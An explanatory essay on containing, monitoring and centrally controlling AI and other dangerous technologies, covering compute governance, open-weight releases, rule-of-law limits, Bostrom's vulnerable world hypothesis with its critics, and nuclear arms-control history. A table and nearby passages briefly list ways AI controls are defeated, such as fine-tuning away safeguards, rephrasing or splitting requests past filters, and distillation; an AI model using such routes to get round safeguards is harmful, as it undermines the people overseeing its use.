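# Containing and monitoring powerful technologies, and the objections to centralised state control

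## What does it mean to contain a technology?

Containing a technology means keeping its spread and use within limits that a society can enforce. Governments already do this with civil aircraft, explosives, opioids and uranium. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the design and assembly of genetic material, raise the question of containment again because a few people with access to either might one day do harm that once required the resources of a state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, reports that in one competition an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal with little human oversight, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a body of real software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological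 or chemical weapons. The report says it is still hard to assess how much practical obstacles hinder people from making such weapons.

### Three senses of the word

Writers on AI use "containment" for at least three things, and they do not always notice when they pass from one to another.

In computer security, containing a technology means isolating a single system. Engineers run an untrusted program in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a machine that usually has no network access and a fixed allowance of memory and storage. Biologists similarly keep dangerous pathogens in sealed laboratories. Isolation protects people only from the isolated system, not from copies elsewhere.

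Limiting who has a technology at all is a different task, which nuclear diplomats call nonproliferation. A strategy paper by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang makes nonproliferation one of three policies for AI, alongside deterrence between states. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, promotes the paper.

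Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, defines containment broadly. In *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), an excerpt from his book *The Coming Wave*, he calls it the "overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in development or already in public use. In an interview, Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he said people should always be able to slow a technology down or stop it altogether. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he gives modern aircraft as an example of success, which he thinks are safe because of a very strict licensing regime.

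Containment is very different from nonproliferation, as aircraft show. Airlines in nearly every country own planes, but regulators can still ground them. Only a handful of states have nuclear weapons, yet Suleyman (2024) argues in *Containment for AI* that no one has ever truly contained them, citing the record of accidents and close calls.

In that essay Suleyman also distinguishes his idea from the American diplomat George Kennan's policy of containing the Soviet Union, and from the "sealed box", which he would reserve for things like rogue malware or an engineered pathogen. He wants AI to keep developing under society's control, with people still able to refuse it as a last resort. His methods include regulation, treaties, licensing and hiring critics into AI companies. This definition is so wide that almost any sensible policy counts as containment, which makes it difficult to say when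 containment has failed. Suleyman also does not always keep to it. In a later essay, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he writes that people will have to contain a self-improving AI constantly, and there he means containing the AI system itself.

### Monitoring, access restriction and coordination

Monitoring means collecting information on who holds, builds or uses a technology, and for what purpose. For example, a pharmacy monitors opioids by keeping a register of sales. The register lets an inspector notice a customer who has visited six pharmacies in a week, but it does not stop a sale.

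Access restriction means deciding in advance who may have or use a technology. A quarry company that wants explosives must first get a permit, and a dealer who sells to a buyer without one breaks the law. Dealers do much of the work, because they have to check that buyers have permits.

Coordination means that several parties hold to the same limit because each expects the others to. In an arms treaty, two governments can each give up a class of missile that neither would give up alone. Neither trusts the other to comply unchecked, so such treaties usually provide for verification, for example by inspectors or satellites.

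In practice these measures depend on one another. Without monitoring, a permit system catches only the careless, and a treaty relies on trust. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use the slightly different categories of visibility, allocation and enforcement. Allocation is the useful addition, because a government can influence which AI systems developers build, and when, by subsidising some of them, without forbidding anything.

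### From chip to user

The most capable AI models need thousands of specialised chips, linked together in large data centres. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes computing power, or "compute", the easiest ingredient of AI to govern, because an authority can count chips and keep them from a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share.

Next, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The model is a network of simple connected units. Whenever it makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections. Together, the weights hold what the model has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs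 hundreds of millions of dollars. In a second stage, fine-tuning, the developer shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. This stage uses less computing and more human labour.

Training an AI model produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, so containing it depends heavily on what the developer does with the file.

One choice is to keep the weights on the company's own servers. Users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. The company can then check who its customers are, filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, suspend an account or withdraw the model.

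The other is to publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the developer then loses the ability to control access, monitor use and roll back a release. Others can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and share the altered copy. Publication cannot be undone, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

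Running and modifying the largest models still takes a lot of computing and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Openness also lets outside researchers inspect the model, lets a hospital keep sensitive data on its own premises, and spreads the power to build and govern AI beyond a few companies and countries. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open models and so has an interest in the practice, though its account of what a developer loses through openness runs against that interest.

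A control could act at any of these steps.

| Step | What a control could do there | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Require export licences or a register of owners | Smuggling; better algorithms that need fewer chips |
| Training | Make developers or cloud companies report large runs, or seek permission for them | Small specialised models that need little computing |
| Weights | Set security standards against theft | A single leaked copy |
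| Release through a company's servers | Check users, filter requests, log use, withdraw the model | Users who rephrase a request or split it into harmless-looking parts |
| Open-weight release | Test the model and decide before publication | Nearly all later control has gone |

Developers can also get around the controls in the table through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation alone cannot make the student better than the best models, but it can copy part of a closed model's ability even if the weights never leave the company's servers. The report also notes that spreading training over several data centres has made some developers less dependent on one large installation. Chip controls that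 work today may therefore be less effective in a few years.

### Who could hold the control

Somebody has to do the permitting and refusing, and the candidates differ in speed and reach, and in whom they answer to.

The company that develops a model is the first to control it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such commitments remain voluntary, so a company can usually loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them. An industry body can write a common standard, but it seldom has power over companies that don't join. A statutory regulator, such as an aviation authority, can compel companies to comply, but only within the powers set by the legislature that created it.

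A national executive, meaning a president or a cabinet with its ministries and security agencies, can act faster than a legislature and on secret information. In 2026, the United States executive began to decide in practice which users get the most capable AI models, and when. An international body can act across borders, but only as far as its member states consent.

Control is centralised when one authority, usually a national executive, can permit, forbid or direct the use of a technology. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines centralisation as the degree to which a single institution oversees an issue, and treats it as a spectrum. World trade is near the centralised end, under the World Trade Organization, while environmental policy is much less centralised, with hundreds of separate agreements.

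History gives reasons both for and against centralising control. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged industry to adopt substitute chemicals called hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. No single body had the authority to settle the resulting conflict with climate policy, which lasted for decades. A central institution might have settled it sooner. But a central institution is slow to set up and gives lobbyists a single place to apply pressure, and if it fails, so does everything under it.

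Cihon and colleagues write about international bodies, but the same scale of centralisation applies within a single country. How widely control is shared is separate from how strict the rules are. If an agency grants licences under a statute, the courts hear appeals and the legislature can change the rules, control is less centralised than under a presidential order that takes effect immediately, even if both keep the same model off the market.

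### What liberal democracies ask of such a power

Liberal democracies routinely give officials dangerous powers, subject to conditions. *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025), from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, sets out many of those conditions. The checklist is a tool for assessing a country, and not every item is meant to be mandatory everywhere. It still carries weight. Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights refer to it, according to *The Rule of Law Checklist*, the Council of Europe's guide to the document.

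Public authorities may use only the powers that a law defines and limits, so an official who blocks the release of an AI model should be able to name the statute that allows it. This requirement also applies in emergencies. Ombudsman Malta's *Updated Council of Europe checklist sets clear standards for governance* explains that the checklist covers whether emergency powers have strict safeguards and time limits.

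People must also be able to find the rules and foresee how they apply. A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training should know whether it will need permission and on what grounds an agency could refuse.

Independent courts must be able to review what the executive and the legislature do, and authority must be divided so that no single office writes the rules, applies them and judges complaints about them. In its 2025 revision of the Rule of Law Checklist, the Venice Commission made checks and balances and constitutional review separate benchmarks because the rule of law had weakened in several countries since 2016.

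Legal protections for privacy and free speech come mainly from other texts, since the checklist covers human rights only where they relate to the rule of law. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in Article 8 and expression in Article 10, and the Fourth and First Amendments to the United States Constitution protect much of the same. None of these rights is absolute. Under the Convention, a state may interfere if the measure has a legal basis and is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as public safety. Monitoring who uses an AI model, or forbidding someone to publish one, would have to pass tests of this kind.

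Leaving control with companies does not solve the problem of accumulated power. The Venice Commission holds that the rule of law requires limits on such power wherever it lies, including with private actors whose power rivals or exceeds that of public bodies.

### The dilemma

Weak control may let someone cause a disaster that stronger control would have prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a single sufficiently destructive invention could leave a society with no safe option except very intrusive policing. But those who hold strong control may use it for other purposes. Suleyman acknowledges both risks. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes his warnings that complete openness would push humanity off a "narrow path" and that "overreach on control is a fast track to dystopia".

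His case for the second fear rests on a change in what states can do. In a book excerpt published by Scroll.in as *A new book shows how the Covid-19 pandemic exacerbated digital surveillance*, he argues that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century wanted to manage every part of life and failed partly because they lacked the tools. AI may remove that obstacle. He cites a New York Times investigation in which police in China's Fujian province estimated that they held 2.5 billion facial images. This example comes from a one-party state, and it does not show that a licensing office in a democracy would lead to similar surveillance. Sastry and colleagues nonetheless see a milder form of the danger in their own, much narrower proposals for governing compute, and they list threats to privacy and the concentration of power among the risks.

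Timing makes the choice harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people unprotected. Either mistake can be difficult to reverse, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and a government that relies on watching its citizens may not want to stop.

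## Why would a free society accept much stronger control?

Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford made the best-known case for much stronger control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that someone has invented a weapon that almost anyone could make, and works out what a government would have to do to prevent the destruction of its cities.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care.

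Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, which he calls "easy nukes", a battery, some metal and some glass would have been enough.

Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the American government had closed physics departments, the students it threw out would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery anyway. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a few cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning the wrong materials. In his pessimistic version, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars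 with nuclear weapons.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom's claim is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define this condition, and the present world has all of them:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal.
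- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15% is more than double the combined death toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks even people who deeply distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

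He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might stabilise the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that its users overlook | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter | Caution by the first users, and control over those who follow |
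| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause it | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first survives almost unharmed | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance, plus policing where the damaging acts are hard to see |

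A weapon can create a Type 1 vulnerability without being both very easy to make and very destructive. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. But Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release.

Scientists have made the kind of error that Type 0 requires, although it sounds the most far-fetched of the types. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. In 1942, physicists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it would not.

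### Why gentler remedies fall short

Stopping technological development altogether would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, which Bostrom thinks is unrealistic and so costly that it would be a catastrophe in itself. He supports a narrower policy, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defences arrive before the threats, or soon after them. For example, he would discourage work on using lasers to enrich uranium and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. But if attack remains much easier than defence, this policy only delays the danger.

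Changing people's motives does little to reduce the Type 1 risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would need to devastate civilisation. Suppose that 1,000 people would attack, and that the number needed could be anywhere from one to 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the attackers to 500 helps only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000, which has about a 10% chance. With a million attackers and a range extending to a million, the chance that halving helps is about 5%.

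Motives matter more when a few states hold the weapon, since a change of attitude in two governments might be enough to prevent disaster. Changing attitudes would help less when the damage comes from many people acting out of ordinary self-interest. Bostrom suspects that a private gain of under 1% of income would tempt half the world's people to do something slightly harmful, even if the total harm were ruinous.

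Deterrence does not stop people who do not mind being caught. Secrecy fails when others can rediscover the secret. Restricting materials works well for uranium, but not for a material as common as glass.

This leaves Bostrom with two general remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons not to. Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

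### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how else people could use the system.

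He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For today's 8.2 billion people, that would total about $1.15 trillion a year. The $140 figure is hypothetical, not an estimate of what such a system would cost.

If destroying a city became easy, policing would have to be extremely reliable to prevent it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it. Even at one in a million, there would be about 8,200 such people worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss about eight.

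The destruction of eight cities would be an unprecedented horror, but if a million people died in each, the dead would be about 0.1% of humanity, far below Bostrom's threshold. If each attacker could instead release a pathogen that killed billions, even one successful attack would be too many. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 8,200 attackers, the police would need to keep the chance of missing any given one to about 1 in 820,000. So the case for total surveillance depends on both how much harm one person can do and how many people would do it.

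Bostrom also argues that waiting for proof could be fatal. A surveillance system takes years to build, but a laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon the next. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on. One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to agree before anyone could use the system.

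Bostrom's argument is conditional, though readers often take it as a proposal. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. If it is true, it gives a reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, and the strength of that reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He says almost nothing about the difficulties and only briefly lists the dangers, which include stronger despots, more timid speech and a world government that nobody could replace. People would have to weigh the difficulties and dangers separately. He would start with modest steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and better tracking of key equipment.

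### Three other routes to strong control

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that people's moral instincts evolved in small groups, so most people care chiefly about those close to them and about the near future. Technology, they add, has greatly increased the harm a few people can do. They think liberal democracies may have to accept more surveillance to prevent terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and they doubt that voters will make large sacrifices for strangers or future generations. Their best-known remedy is moral enhancement, possibly by biomedical means, to make people more altruistic and more concerned with justice.

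This account helps explain why a free society might refuse control that it needed. But the officials who ran the surveillance would have the same evolved instincts as everyone else, so the account is equally a reason to distrust them.

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman argues that inventors lose control of their inventions as they spread. Henry Ford had no way to prevent car crashes, and decades later, the physicists who built the first nuclear weapons had no way to prevent their use. Suleyman proposes ten steps towards containment, which he pictures as concentric circles. The innermost is technical safety, the work of a fairly small number of specialists. The later steps involve more and more of society, through regulation, cultural change and mass movements.

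A reviewer for Air University, the United States Air Force's centre for military education, calls most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost, but values them as a start to the conversation. Suleyman acknowledges that containment is close to impossible. In a passage that Business Monthly quotes, he writes that people must walk the "narrow path" between openness and excessive control for ever, and that a single misstep is enough to fall. That warning is hard to reconcile with his programme, because ten difficult reforms that each succeed only in part do not offer much safety if one mistake is fatal.

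Peter Barnett makes a more cautious argument in *The Closing Window* (2026). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Barnett worries that governments might one day want to restrain AI development and find that they no longer can, but he does not call for a halt now.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could take the option away, and classes five of them, including algorithmic progress, as almost impossible to reverse. He cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would need about 120 in four years' time. At the faster rate, it would need about three after two years. Authorities who can find a hall full of chips would not be able to find three in a bedroom.

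Another point of no return is the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if the developer never releases it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, and no one knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. Since nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return lies, Barnett wants governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip-making concentrated in a few places, requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, and beginning talks between the United States and China.

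This argument needs weaker premises than Bostrom's, because a government can accept it without believing that catastrophe is likely. The government only has to think that it might later want an option that costs little to keep now and could not be recovered once lost. The argument is weakest in assuming that the cost is small. Barnett says his measures would impose relatively small costs today, but he gives no figure. He also says that the machinery for slowing or steering AI is largely the same as the machinery for halting it, so a government that builds it to keep an option open immediately acquires much of the power to halt AI.

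### Is the world vulnerable?

Some critics doubt that individuals are becoming more dangerous. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the lethality of weapons had risen very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams.

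This is good evidence against the claim that the danger has been rising steadily. It is much weaker evidence against Bostrom, whose argument doesn't depend on a trend. In his story, the amount one person could destroy would have seemed flat until somebody connected the battery. Cost is also a poor guide to things that people can steal or copy. A leading AI model, for instance, is expensive to build but almost free to copy.

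Hanson also worries that extreme, unlikely scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every such scenario that calls for more government, someone can invent another that calls for less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. This objection weakens the step from "possible" to "we should prepare for it", though it doesn't refute the hypothesis. The strength of Bostrom's case for surveillance depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and he never estimates that probability.

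Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, takes the hypothesis more seriously. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts it with a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with policing and governance as limited as they are now. Nielsen writes of civilisation being extinguished, whereas Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15% of people, so a world could be friendly by Nielsen's definition and still vulnerable by Bostrom's. Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two hypotheses.

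His examples mostly support Bostrom's argument. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, where fire is almost unknown. Its inhabitants would have no reason to suspect that a spark and a little oxygen could set the surface alight until they understood the chemistry, and by then anyone could do it. He also argues that a simple catastrophe may be possible even if it has never happened by chance, because someone who understands the science can search deliberately for what random natural processes have not produced.

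However, Nielsen also points out that the laws of physics alone do not determine whether there is an easy way to cause catastrophe. A molecule that causes a pandemic in one population may do little harm in another whose immune systems can fight it. If so, a technology can become more or less dangerous after it has been invented.

Some defenders of rapid progress build on this to argue that faster research by more people makes the world safer, because many dangerous inventions have an antidote still in the urn. Vaccines or better protective equipment, for example, might defeat an engineered virus without anyone wearing a freedom tag. If the urn holds one black ball and its antidote, a society that draws one ball at a time has an even chance of drawing the black ball first. Drawing both at once means it never faces the danger without the antidote.

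The objection that antidotes such as vaccines would protect us is the most direct challenge to the hypothesis, because it denies that devastation would follow under present conditions. But even after a vaccine is invented, it has to reach billions of people, while an attacker needs to release a virus only once. The objection also faces a logical problem. Bostrom defines a black ball as a technology that devastates civilisation unless policing or governance changes, so a technology that vaccines could contain would not be one. The critics are therefore making a prediction about which technologies are possible, and neither they nor Bostrom can yet test it.

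### Would the remedy work?

Other replies grant that a black ball may exist but question what Bostrom would do about it. The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating invention as a lottery. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that researchers can spot dangerous branches early. He says a good car mechanic knows which parts do what and which are likely to fail, rather than monitoring every part.

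He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's framework, and it fits fairly well, since Bostrom also thinks people can sometimes guess a ball's colour before they draw it. But nobody has seen a black ball, so we lack the kind of experience a mechanic gets from seeing thousands of broken cars. A published map of dangerous technologies would also help the people it was meant to stop. Bostrom similarly warns in a note that work on assessing risks can itself reveal dangerous information.

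Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, and proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of it. In Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Heavy surveillance might therefore create more of the people it was supposed to catch, which would seem to justify more surveillance.

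He relies on a novel and scholarship on totalitarian ideology, and doesn't count would-be destroyers under different governments. Bostrom's own arithmetic also suggests that the effect would be small. If halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers the risk only a little, doubling it should raise the risk only a little too. The effect would be more serious where the police miss some attackers, because the police who missed eight would miss sixteen if there were twice as many.

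Another objection is that a powerful government might not use its power for the intended purpose. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make a problem like "safe first strike" trivial to solve, because the authority could simply forbid it. But governments can already tax fossil fuels, and many subsidise them instead because the subsidies help well-organised groups. The comparison is limited, since no industry lobbies for the destruction of cities. It applies better to rules on research, where companies and ministries could gain a lot from deciding which technologies count as dangerous. A surveillance state might also want dangerous weapons for itself, and it could become a lasting tyranny.

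Hanson complains that Bostrom looks for overlooked benefits of stronger governance without looking as hard for overlooked costs. Bostrom defends this by saying the costs are already well known. That may be true of ordinary policing, but nobody has lived under a worldwide system that monitors everyone all the time, and researchers have measured the effects of surveillance only on a much smaller scale.

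Nielsen looks for a remedy that keeps most of what liberal societies offer. He has begun to doubt that open, aggressive exploration of basic science can continue forever, and he wants to align markets and liberal institutions with differential technological development, so that people make the world safer out of self-interest as well as conscience. One idea is a tax on the harms that AI companies impose on others, similar to a carbon tax. The tax would not stop a person who wants to destroy a city, but it could influence which tools companies build and sell before that person looks for one. He also sketches "provably beneficial surveillance".

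The political scientists' question of who decides is central to Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's criticism of the wider field in which Bostrom works. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the dominant approach to existential risk relies on utilitarian and transhumanist values that most people do not share, and defines catastrophe as the loss of vast amounts of future value. This criticism largely does not apply to the vulnerable world hypothesis, because someone who cares nothing for the distant future can still object to the death of 15% of humanity.

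Their objection to the remedies is stronger. In an earlier version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp warn that the approach supports dangerous measures and is open to misuse in the name of security, and they want to make its policy recommendations more democratic. Bostrom writes that, so far as his hypothesis is concerned, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would in theory suffice, even if its means were not fully legitimate. A free society could accept all his premises and still refuse to give that power to a government it had not elected.

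## Have dangerous technologies been contained before?

Governments have tried to contain several dangerous technologies since 1945, with very different results. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people once feared. A treaty against biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States restricted the export of encryption for decades, then lifted most of the restrictions. Makers of synthetic DNA began to screen orders for dangerous sequences in the late 2000s, and governments are only now starting to require this.

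### Nuclear weapons

In early 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb. Its government asked a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, how to stop other countries from building one. The group concluded that inspection alone would fail, because a country could run uranium mines and reactors for electricity and switch to bombs later.

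*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, proposes an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium and constantly survey for new deposits. This would have made cheating easy to recognise, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess what its owner intended. The report does not settle how such a powerful body would answer to the countries it controlled, which it says would need "extraordinary care and ingenuity".

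The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal by adding automatic punishment for violators. He also insisted that no country could veto a punishment. Time's *Atomic Age*, a report from the period, pointed out that a country willing to commit a major violation would probably also refuse to accept punishment.

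The two sides also disagreed about who should move first. The United States proposed reducing its arsenal in stages, each following a stage of international control, while the Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before serious talks, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune that the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Department of Energy's *International Control* says the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

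A more tactful negotiator would probably have failed as well. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. It quotes Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, as saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and knew that President Truman would not give up his.

Meanwhile, Congress tried secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on bomb materials and made almost all information about building a bomb secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out. This did little to delay other countries. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had already passed on designs from the wartime project, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The Act also cut Britain off from American atomic research, though Britain had helped build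 the American bomb, and it tested its own in 1952. In 1954 the government withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory and advised Acheson and Lilienthal, and so lost the advice of one of the people who understood the weapon best.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is less demanding than the Baruch Plan. Five countries may keep their nuclear weapons, though they promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but they run their own reactors and fuel plants. Los Alamos National Laboratory regards safeguards as part of the Baruch Plan's legacy.

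Safeguards work much like an audit. A plant's operator keeps a ledger of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the ledger with their own measurements. For each period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 109 kg, the missing kilogram may be stuck in the pipes, it may have been stolen, or the measurements may be wrong. Cameras and seals help inspectors work out which of these happened.

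The IAEA judges missing nuclear material against a "significant quantity", roughly the smallest amount that might be enough for a bomb. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, lists this as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At a large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, measurement errors alone can exceed this amount. If the plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without any theft.

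The thresholds may also be too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that are lower than the official figures even for countries with little technical skill. If those estimates are right, a loss too small to count as significant could still be enough for a weapon.

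Accounting also misses plants that nobody has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The IAEA says in a text from the American Nuclear Society that more than two-thirds of the states with safeguards agreements have a protocol in force, but that funding has not kept up with demand. *Fissile Materials Basics*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that the agency also has no legal power over how countries protect their material from theft.

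A favourable IAEA report can therefore mean less than it seems to. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency found everything under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan to be in peaceful use. All three countries have nuclear weapons, which they make outside safeguards.

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Inspections cost little compared with defence budgets, but distrust of them contributed to a far more expensive war. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly because they alleged that it had revived its nuclear programme, although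 IAEA inspectors had found no evidence of this.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. These arrangements made the treaty inexpensive to run and easy for states to sign.

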